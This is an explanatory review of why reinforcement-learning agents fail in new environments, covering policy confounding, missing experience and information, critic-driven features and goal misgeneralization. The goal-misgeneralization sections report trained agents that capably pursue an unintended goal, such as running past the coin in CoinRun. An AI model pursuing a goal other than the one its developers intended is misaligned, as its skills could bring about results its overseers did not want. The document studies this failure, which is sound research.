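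The clearest evidence that larger networks can rely more on shortcuts comes from image classification. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. They gave extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. As the networks became wider, average error fell, but error on the worst-performing group rose from 25.6% to more than 60%. Small networks had to learn a rule that worked for both common and rare groups, but large ones could use the shortcut for the common groups and memorize the rare exceptions.

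In simulations, Sagawa and colleagues found that making a network larger caused this harm only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was clearer than the relevant one. Song and colleagues' artificial tasks always contain an exact version of the relevant information, which may be why larger networks did better there. In a game with tiny enemies and a large, clear background, the result could be closer to the one for the photographs.

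### What the two-part model leaves out

In the model, the relevant and irrelevant parts stay in fixed places, so a penalty on the weights applied to the irrelevant part would solve the problem. This is why Song and colleagues studied only implicit regularization. In a real game, clouds move across the screen and enemies pass in front of them, so no fixed set of pixels is always irrelevant. The varying part is also never useful in the model, but in reality varying features such as snow on a road can be useful.

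In its narrower sense, observational overfitting means that an agent relies on irrelevant features in a game whose rules and layout never change. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) uses the term more broadly. It treats all levels of a game as parts of one decision problem, so new layouts are unexplored states of the same environment. This makes the term easier to apply to Procgen, but a low score on a new level then counts as observational overfitting even if nobody has identified an irrelevant feature.

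Learning to estimate value can also make an agent rely on irrelevant features. Algorithms such as PPO train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. Some levels offer more reward than others, so recognizing the level can help the critic even if it doesn't help the actor choose the next move. When the actor and critic share a network, the actor also has access to the features that identify the level.

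Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on Procgen with the actor and critic either sharing a network or using separate ones. Compared with the shared network, the separate actor contained 20% less information about which level the agent was in, and the separate critic contained 35% more. Part of the pressure to recognize training levels therefore seems to come from predicting reward rather than choosing actions.

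Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on the generalization gap:

Gap ≤ √( 2·D²·I / n )

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the information that the actor's internal features carry about the level, and D is a constant such that every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. With D = 20 and 200 levels, the gap can be at most 2 if I is 1 nat (about 1.4 bits), and at most 1 if I is a quarter of that. An actor whose features carry little information about the level must therefore have a small gap. An actor whose features carry a lot can also have a small gap, because it may not use that information.

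The worked example supplies every value of s, whatever the agent does, but most agents have to reach a state before they can learn from it. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) studies linear-quadratic problems in which the learned policy is tested from starting states not used in training. It finds that the policy's performance from those states depends on how much of the state space the system explores from the training starts. An agent's behaviour also determines which features it sees together, so that behaviour can create a misleading correlation even in a single environment whose appearance never changes.

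## How can an agent's own behaviour create misleading correlations?

An agent that has settled on one way of doing a task passes through the same few situations again and again. Features that can vary independently in the environment may then always occur together in the agent's experience because of the routes it takes. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. It can happen even when the training environment contains every situation the agent will later face, because the agent's own policy keeps it away from most of them.

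Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot heads for the coffee machine through the printer room and comes back with copies. In training, it had entered that room only when someone wanted copies, so it could choose its task from the room alone and ignore the order. They use the term out-of-trajectory generalization for the ability to cope with an unfamiliar path through a familiar world.

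### The Frozen T-Maze

The Frozen T-Maze reduces this situation to a small grid. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then move right, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. After the first step the agent sees only its own location, but its network also receives a stack of recent observations, so the signal remains available.

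One good strategy is to remember the signal until the end of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. But several routes are equally short, and the agent may come to move up at the first step whenever the signal is green and down whenever it is purple. If the two routes never share a cell, the agent's location shows which signal it saw. The agent can then earn the full reward without any memory by following rules such as "on the upper path, go to the green goal".

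To test for this habit, the experimenters put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw green and went up now ends up on the lower path. If it relies on its location, it continues to the purple goal and receives the penalty. The agent could also have walked between the paths in the original maze, so the ice only forces it into situations that were always possible.

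### Observing a feature and setting it

The formal definition compares what happens when a feature takes some value in the normal course of events with what happens when an experimenter sets it to that value. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's network uses, such as the location. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and some action a,

R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)

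The left side is the reward for the action when the agent has reached Φ(s) by following its policy. The "do" on the right side means that the experimenter intervenes to fix Φ(s), while everything the representation leaves out can take any possible value, including values that never occur under the policy. The definition also covers cases in which the two sides have different next states instead of different rewards.

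In the maze, the comparison gives

R_π(location = green goal) = +1

R_π(do(location = green goal)) = +1 or −1

An agent that follows its usual policy reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so the reward there is always +1. If someone places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward depends on which signal it saw, and would average 0 if both signals were equally likely.

The signal affects the reward directly, since it determines which goal is correct. It also affects the agent's location, but only because the agent bases its first move on the signal. If the agent moved at random, its location would be independent of the signal, and predicting the reward would require knowing both the signal and the location.

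Suau and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a smallest set of variables that predicts rewards and next states everywhere in the environment. If some of those variables are enough on their own in the states that a policy visits, then the policy confounds that reduced set. The theorem identifies what an agent could ignore without losing reward in training, but experiments are needed to show whether a network does ignore it.

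### When the agent can see everything

The T-Maze agent has to remember something it can no longer see, but even an agent that sees the whole state can learn to ignore a feature it will need, if its own policy keeps that feature from varying. This happens in a second grid world, Diversion. The grid has seven columns and two rows, and the agent always sees eight binary numbers, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route to the goal runs along the top row. Once the agent keeps to that route, the row number never changes, and the column alone is enough to choose each move. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where it needs the row number it has learned to ignore.

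In the third grid world, Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other end. It can't see whether it has the key, so it must work this out from where it has been. In training, the agent always starts near the key and always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key, and an agent that relies on its location tries to open the door anyway.

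In all three cases the agent stops using something relevant. Policy confounding can also make an irrelevant feature useful. In another example from Suau and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start and sees both its location and the time. If it always takes the same route, the time alone determines the next move, much like the timer in *Sonic*. If the agent relies only on the time, a single delay would put every later move in the wrong place.

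### How PPO loses a skill it had learned

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in the three grid worlds with ten random seeds each, and regularly tested them in the altered versions. PPO's average return in the altered versions first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to a particular path. DQN continued to perform optimally in both versions long after its policy had settled. An agent could therefore learn enough from the original tasks to solve the altered ones, but further training made PPO worse at the altered tasks without lowering its training return.

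A direct intervention in the T-Maze supports this explanation. The experimenters switched the signal from green to purple in the PPO agent's stack of observations, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect in the upper right cell, next to the goals. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, while the effect at the start of the maze had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal when choosing a goal, but later stopped using it for that choice.

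PPO learns only from the experience of its current policy. Once that policy follows two fixed paths, every batch of training data contains the same correlation, and nothing in the data keeps the agent's later moves dependent on the signal. DQN also learns from older experience in its replay buffer, including its early exploration. In the T-Maze, DQN maintained its performance on the ice with 100,000 stored experiences, but with 10,000 its performance declined after the initial exploration. A full buffer discards its oldest experiences first, so a small one soon holds only paths from recent, very similar policies. Buffer size also affected DQN in the other two grid worlds.

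A larger replay buffer isn't safer against every kind of change. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues found that DQN agents with smaller buffers performed better when the bricks were recoloured. Old experience adds a greater variety of paths but no new brick colours.

Random actions can also break the correlation. When a random action replaced PPO's choice 20% of the time, its performance in the icy maze no longer declined. DQN with the small buffer also avoided the decline if it kept taking 10% of its actions at random instead of reducing that share to zero. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but they were not enough in Key2Door.

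This is probably because one random step can move an agent to the other path in the T-Maze, whereas reaching the door without the key takes a long run of wrong moves. In *Breaking Habits*' calculations for a slightly different version of Key2Door, an agent that picks the better of two moves 90% of the time has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell beside the door. Even an agent that moves at random has it on 83% of them.

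### How the advantage function weakens a habit

*Breaking Habits*, a follow-up from June 2025, traces part of the problem to how an algorithm weights its experience. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the probability of each action they have tried in proportion to a weight. The simplest weight is the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Most implementations use the advantage instead, which subtracts the expected return from the state as a whole:

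A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Its usual purpose is to make learning less noisy. The follow-up paper shows that it also has an effect on habits. If the estimate of V uses only the representation Φ(s), then

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

Here P is the share of this state-action combination among all occasions that look the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other combinations. The first factor gives less weight to whatever the agent does most often.

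In the paper's version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key. Suppose V nevertheless depends only on location and the agent moves at random. Beside the door, it has the key 83.2% of the time and moves right half of those times, so P is 0.416. Moving right with the key has a Q-value of 1, and the other combinations of key status and action average 0.477. The advantage of moving right with the key is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477), or about 0.305. The table compares this with the advantage of moving right without the key, and with the results under a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time.

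| Moving right beside the door | Q-value | Advantage, random policy | Advantage, 90% best actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as weights, every routine success reinforces "move right" at full strength, while a failed attempt without the key has a weight of zero and so never discourages the move. With advantages as weights, routine successes soon contribute almost nothing, and the rare failure causes a strong correction. Both weights would produce the same update if averaged over unlimited data. They differ in practice because training uses small batches, and in many batches the agent has the key on every visit to that cell.

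In experiments with ten seeds, PPO agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and altered versions of all three grid worlds, while those trained with Q-values did poorly in the altered versions. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

Normalization probably explains why PPO failed in the 2023 results even though it normally uses advantages. Most PPO implementations normalize the advantages, rescaling them in each batch to a standard spread. If a batch contains only routine successes with tiny advantages, rescaling makes them large again. PPO agents with normalization did fail in the altered environments.

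It is less certain why advantages help. In the T-Maze, the agent trained with advantages still used the signal throughout the maze after 100,000 steps, but it also still followed several routes, whereas the Q-value agent had settled on one route per colour. Advantages may therefore have helped partly by keeping the agent's experience varied, as well as by changing the weight of each experience. The proof also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from returns the agent collected. If a network estimated them from the same reduced representation, the formula would no longer hold. The paper therefore offers advantages as a way to weaken habits, without guaranteeing that the agent will use the right features.

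### Beyond grid worlds

Both papers rely on the same three grid worlds, which Suau and colleagues built to expose the problem. The results don't show how often it occurs in realistic settings, and the follow-up draws no conclusions about complex environments. Because the grid worlds are small, the experimenters know exactly which feature matters and can change it alone, which makes the evidence for the mechanism unusually direct. But each grid world has a narrow range of starts and a feature that becomes completely redundant along the best path. Many real tasks have varied starts and unpredictable events, which would weaken such correlations, but they also have many more features that could accompany progress. The grid worlds therefore can't show whether habits are rarer or more common in real tasks.

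Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran the largest relevant experiment, in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, with ten agents for each combination of robot and algorithm. Each agent then took over from the others mid-run, much as Witty and colleagues had agents take over games of Amidar. To make sure the handover states were manageable, they recorded 200 runs by each agent, kept the best 100, and picked five handover points from each run. The new agent passed if it continued for 500 steps without falling.

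The table gives the percentage of failures when the original agent carried on and when another agent trained with the same algorithm took over.

| Robot (original agent → new agent) | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 → 38.0 | 0.6 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 |
| Walker2d, two legs | 0.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 36.9 | 0.0 → 70.1 |
| Hopper, one leg | 0.4 → 32.6 | 0.5 → 19.8 | 0.9 → 56.5 |
| Ant, four legs | 0.6 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 |

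The low failure rates of the original agents show that the states were recoverable. Ant is the mild exception, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over. PPO did worst on the other three robots, as the theory of policy confounding would predict for the only on-policy method in the table. However, the PPO agents trained for one million steps and the SAC and TD3 agents for three million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

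Lan and colleagues watched the humanoids run and saw that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed between agents. An agent that took over from another first had to change the robot's posture to its own, and most failures happened during this transition. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents, the failure rate was 30.7% after 100 steps and eventually reached 38.0%.

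Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. An agent that always runs in one posture may rely on features that predict the right movement only in that posture. The takeover results are consistent with this, but nobody has identified such a feature and changed it on its own. The failures could also have happened without a misleading correlation, if the agents never learned to recover from postures they had never been in.

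More varied starting points helped in either case. Lan and colleagues first let SAC agents begin most training episodes from states that other trained agents had reached. When these states came from only one other agent, the humanoid's failure rate after taking over from SAC agents rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's runs. When they came from sixteen agents, the rate fell to 13.2%.

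Their main method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, needs no other agents. It starts about 90% of training episodes from states that the agent itself reached earlier in training, favouring those to which the agent now assigns a low value. Favouring low-value states is sensible because the SAC agents' value estimates were lower, on average, in the states where they went on to fail. The method cut the failure rate to 5.8% without reducing the agent's normal return. It requires an environment that can return to a stored state, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a physical robot.

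Storing more experience was much less effective. With an unlimited replay buffer, the humanoid's failure rate fell only from 38.0% to 34.1%, and Walker2d's rose from 26.9% to 41.3%. The remedy that worked for DQN in the grid worlds therefore doesn't carry over reliably. One possible reason is that a buffer only preserves records of old situations, whereas restarting from them lets the agent practise with its current policy.

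Planning algorithms can also depend on the paths they trained on. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that this model is inaccurate when evaluating policies not encountered in training, which limits how much planning can improve the agent. *Breaking Habits* lists this as evidence of policy confounding, though a shortage of relevant data could have the same effect.

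Reinforcement learning can also broaden an agent's experience. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares robot models that learned by trial and error with models that learned to copy demonstrations. During training, the trial-and-error models moved the arm through a wider range of positions and orientations. In the examples shown, they also recovered when a grasp failed or an object moved partway through a task, while the copying models carried on despite the error.

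An agent's range of behaviour depends on both its starting policy and its training objective. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) starts from pretrained policies with many different behaviours, which ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce to a few that earn reward. Its version of PPO scores several attempts together and favours sets that are both successful and diverse. Agents trained this way coped better with large changes to the starting state, although these tests too used simple simulated environments.

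In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave language models a test that resembles a takeover. They interrupted a model's reasoning about one problem with a passage of its reasoning about another, then let it continue. On maths problems that all 15 models had reliably solved, the average success rate fell to 74.9%. The model with the best maths scores recovered 33.4% of the time, while one of the smallest recovered 98.4% of the time. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning after training on worked solutions improved recovery by 15.3% to 28.9%. Li and Goyal suggest that this is because the worked solutions showed only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning exposed the models to failed attempts and rewarded them for recovering.

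## How can reliance on wrong cues be told apart from other causes of failure?

Failure has at least four possible explanations other than a misleading cue. The agent may lack experience of the situation, or lack information about which environment it is in. Learning to predict return may have distorted its policy, or it may be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. For example, an agent that never learned to recover from a bad position will fail there whatever is in the background. An experimenter therefore has to change what the agent has practised or what it can find out, as well as the suspected cue.

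### Missing experience

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) introduces a task in which irrelevant features cannot cause failure. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. In training, it always starts in the same corner, four moves from the goal along one edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of −0.04. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away. The grid, the rules and the goal stay the same.

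The agent uses tabular Q-learning, with a separate value for every action in every cell, rather than a neural network, so there is no image to misread. The test is also barely harder than training, since the best possible return is 1.72 in the test and 1.88 in training. But an agent that circles until the 250-step limit gets −10.

Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. The common ε-greedy method takes a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The alternative, called UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the action with the highest

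Q(s, a) + c·√(log t / N(s, a))

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, t is the total number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action that the agent has tried 4 times gets a bonus five times as large as one it has tried 100 times.

Over 100 runs, both methods quickly reached the best possible return from the training start. From the test start, UCB reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely between runs, even at their best setting, where they took a random action 90% of the time. Random moves seldom explore the far side of the grid thoroughly, and the agent doesn't need that side to do well in training. The results were similar in a larger grid where, during the test only, wind blew the agent two cells off course 40% of the time.

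Performance depended on more than the number of visits. Two methods that learn from whole episodes, policy gradient and Sarsa(λ), also beat ε-greedy Q-learning, although their exploration was just as simple. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because a single successful episode immediately improves the estimates for every state along the way. Both methods are on-policy, while Q-learning is off-policy. However, in the grid worlds built to study policy confounding, on-policy PPO did worse than off-policy DQN, so which type of algorithm copes better with unfamiliar states depends on the task.

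An agent that explores too little may also be unable to tell a good rule from a bad one. In the Procgen game Bigfish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. Jiang and colleagues describe a simplified version in which the agent always starts where moving up leads to food and away from a big fish, so the rules "move up" and "avoid the big fish" produce the same behaviour. An agent that has met big fish from several directions has evidence that the two rules differ.

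EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) was developed to test the idea on the full Procgen games. It adds a bonus to QR-DQN for actions whose value is uncertain because the agent has too little experience of them, and it measures this uncertainty by how much five separate estimates disagree. EDE more than doubled QR-DQN's score on new levels, averaged over the middle half of the results. In Bigfish it scored 22.1 on new levels, against 3.7 for PPO.

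However, EDE also scored higher than PPO on Bigfish's training levels, 27.5 against 9.2, so part of its advantage is better learning. In Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, EDE scored 7.2 on the training levels and only 1.5 on new ones, so a large generalization gap remained in at least one game despite better exploration. The grid experiment is stronger evidence that missing experience alone can cause failure, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in games with images.

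### Missing information

More exploration of the training levels would not help an agent that already knows them perfectly but can't be sure how a new level works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map without error, so training teaches it to rely on maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was not the best strategy in any training zoo.

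The robot wrongly acts as if it were as certain in the new zoo as in the old ones. This failure is not a shortcut in the narrow sense, because the map is a relevant and accurate cue.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it is right or has made 20 guesses. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, the agent repeated that guess at every step.

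The agent had no reason to learn anything else, because each training picture has a fixed right answer that the agent can learn. Two modified agents did as well as the original in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely. Poor exploration cannot explain the difference, because Ghosh and colleagues had filled DQN's replay buffer in advance with every possible guess for every training picture.

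Suppose the training data support an 80% chance that a new picture shows a shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat. The table compares three strategies.

| Strategy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4.0 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third | 0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.2 |

The best strategy is to remember which categories have been tried. Without memory, it is best to choose each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. For chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is √0.8 : √0.2, or 2 : 1. Always guessing "shirt" is right most often on the first attempt, but it does worst overall because it can't recover from a mistake.

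The general version of this problem is the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Let P(M | D) be the probability that M is the true environment, given the training data D. At the start of each episode, chance picks an environment M from this distribution without telling the agent which. A policy's expected return is

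J(π) = E over M from P(M | D) [ J_M(π) ]

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. If the initial assumptions behind P are correct, this is exactly the return to expect in the test. The problem is partially observable even when the agent sees everything on the screen, because it doesn't see which M it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still be a poor choice. For example, suppose pressing a switch earns a reward of 1 in 99% of the environments that fit the training data and loses 200 in the other 1%, while not pressing it earns nothing. Always pressing is optimal in 99% of the environments, but it averages 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step. Pressing at random half the time halves that loss, and never pressing avoids it.

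They also tried to reduce the problem in Procgen with a method called LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that has a high probability under at least one of the four. On new levels, LEEP beat ordinary PPO in three of four games. In the Maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell as training continued and ended below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

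The Maze result fits the theory, because a random policy will sometimes find its way out of a maze, while a policy that keeps repeating a wrong turn will not. But training on different samples of levels could also make the policies less likely to use details of particular levels. The picture-guessing experiment is therefore clearer evidence of missing information than the Procgen scores.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a Q-learning agent's learning was limited by not knowing which training level it was in. They gave the agent a label identifying the level, but its training score didn't improve, so the missing information was probably not the limit. This test has little bearing on new levels, because a label the agent has never seen gives it no information about how an unfamiliar level works.

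### Features learned for predicting return

An agent's observation may make the best next action clear without showing how much reward remains. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja, which gives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal to the right. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of objects and the same best first move, to the right, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A PPO agent took 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one.

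With a discount factor of 0.99, the value at the start is about 7.9 in the black level and 6.1 in the blue one. To predict both values correctly, the critic has to tell the levels apart, which it can easily do from the background. An actor that shares the critic's network can then become sensitive to the background too, even though the best action is the same in both levels.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. With more levels, the agents scored higher on new levels but predicted values less accurately. We would expect this if accurate predictions require memorizing levels, but it doesn't prove that memorization caused poor play. Adding levels makes them harder to memorize and also gives the actor more varied experience, so it could have caused each change separately.

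Their experiments with different network designs are more informative. Their method, DAAC, gave the critic its own network and trained the actor's network to predict advantages instead of values, because advantages should depend less on how much of the level remains. DAAC outperformed a version in which the actor's network still predicted values, and another in which a single network did everything.

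DAAC also did better than those versions on the training levels, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better generalization. Comparing DAAC with another method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), largely avoids this problem. The table gives average scores over all 16 Procgen games, with PPO's score set to 100 separately for the training and new levels.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
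|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |

DAAC did better than PPG on new levels despite learning the training levels less well, so better training can't explain its advantage. The methods differ in several ways, however, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. Garcin and colleagues found that an actor with its own network retained less information about which level it was in, which is consistent with less reliance on level-specific cues.

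This explanation describes one way training can make a misleading cue useful, so it is compatible with the idea that the agent relies on such a cue. It is also a reason to measure the actor and the critic separately. If a new background changes the predicted return but not the agent's actions, only the critic relies on the background. The agent needs only the actor to play after training, so an error in the critic alone would do no immediate harm.

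Separating the actor and value networks can't help agents such as DQN, which have no separate actor. Jiang and colleagues found that predicting a distribution of returns, as QR-DQN does, worked better than predicting only the average. Better exploration improved the scores more, so overfitted values were probably only part of those agents' problem.

### A wrong goal pursued with skill

An agent may be able to move through a new level and still go to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

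Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent gets little reward in a new environment because, though it still acts capably, it appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing useful. The difference matters in practice because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about a harmful result.

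Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so varying the levels in other ways gave the agent no reason to prefer one goal over the other. To find out which feature of the end attracted the agents, the researchers let them pass through the final wall. The agents kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic predicted the highest return just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its prediction. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

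When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often in the test, and random placement in more levels reduced this further. They measured deaths and failures to finish separately, so the result reflects a change in where the agents went as well as in how well they moved. They also calculated how often an agent that can't see the coin would touch it by accident.

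A small amount of variation isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar tasks in which a mouse moves through a maze. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

| Intended goal | Wrong goal that also worked in most training levels | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training succeeded |
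|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where the cheese usually is | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish on which it usually lies | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect as many keys as possible | About 10% |

A proof in the same paper helps explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 2% of training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that ignores the right goal in those levels loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can leave the wrong goal in place. The proof shows that this can happen, not that a particular algorithm will prefer the wrong goal.

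Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used training methods that favour levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's actual return. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods select more levels like that. In the corner task, they all succeeded when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. But they need a good estimate of the best possible return, and in the task with keys and chests, poor estimates made one of them do worse than ordinary training.

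The location of the exceptions matters as well as their number. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of CoinRun levels was enough for an agent to reach coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese appeared within a region around one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

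The most extensive follow-up suggests that agents' choices in new situations are often orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or one shape and then another in a second stage of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 different pairs. If an agent's preferences are consistent, one score per object should predict its choices:

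P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When A's score is 1 higher than the other object's, the agent reaches A first about 73% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on some of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each of the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairs.

Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. An agent's behaviour in a new scene can thus depend on a goal that its latest training no longer rewarded. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature becomes the goal evidently depends on the details of the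 task and training.

Consistent choices don't prove that an agent represents a goal internally, because a network that steers towards anything shaped like a cross would also choose consistently. Researchers can still test whether aiming at some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed rule for moving does. Langosco and colleagues did this with example paths in a small grid. When the goal moved and the path led efficiently to the goal's old location, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed. When the start moved and the path got stuck, the probability was 0.07. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, so it would be much harder to apply to a complex game.

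Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with capability failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a readable decision-tree policy as a way to detect goal misgeneralization. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Inspecting the tree revealed before testing that the agent had not learned the general goal, and tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. But under the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, goal misgeneralization requires an agent to competently pursue another goal. An agent that gets stuck is not doing that, so this looks more like a capability failure.

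### The car at the unfamiliar corner

Several of these explanations could fit the Duckietown car that got stuck at a corner beside grass and a lake. To help separate them, an experimenter could remove the suspected cue, the lake and grass, or replace it with scenery that accompanied a different steering action in training. The experimenter could also train the car on that corner, or give it several attempts and a memory of what had failed. The table shows what to expect if only one cause is at work.

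| Cause | Remove the cue | Swap the cue | Practise the corner | Let the car adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Makes the turn | Steering follows the cue | Helps if the scenery varies during practice | Little help while the cue still controls steering |
| Missing experience | Still stuck | Still stuck | Makes the turn | Helps only if it has time to learn the turn |
| Missing information | Usually still stuck | Usually still stuck | Helps here, but not at other new corners | Tries something else and gets through |
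| Features learned for predicting return | Predicted return changes, and steering improves if it uses the same features | Predicted return follows the cue, and steering may too | Helps here, but may add another memorized scene | Little help without retraining |
| Wrong goal | Drives well, but no longer to the cue | Drives well to wherever the cue is now | Helps only if practice separates the two goals | Helps only if it can discover that the goals differ |

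If the car has learned a wrong goal, the relevant cue is whatever marks the place it seeks, which may not be the lake. An agent can sometimes adapt without further reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that continued to learn in levels with moved coins learned the right goal, although it received no reward information there.

A wrong goal is unlikely to be the main cause, because the car reportedly got stuck instead of driving smoothly to the wrong place. Missing experience is more plausible, since the car also did badly on a zigzag route with familiar scenery. The lake may also have contributed. Success after practising the lake corner wouldn't show whether it did, because the practice would make both the turn and the scenery familiar.

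A better experiment would give two copies of the car equal amounts of extra training, one on the difficult corner with familiar scenery and the other on simple turns beside grass and water. Both would then attempt the original corner. If only the first copy succeeded, the car had lacked experience of the turn. If only the second succeeded, the scenery had been the problem.

If both copies succeeded, the two causes probably produced the failure together. Suppose the car completes 95% of turns when everything is familiar, 85% when only the scenery is new, 75% when only the corner is new, and 10% when both are new. The separate losses are 10 and 20 percentage points, but the combined loss is 85. Perhaps the car steers slightly wide on a turn it has never practised, which brings the lake into view. Either familiar scenery or practice on the turn would then restore most of its performance, so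 an experimenter who tried only one of these remedies would miss the other cause.

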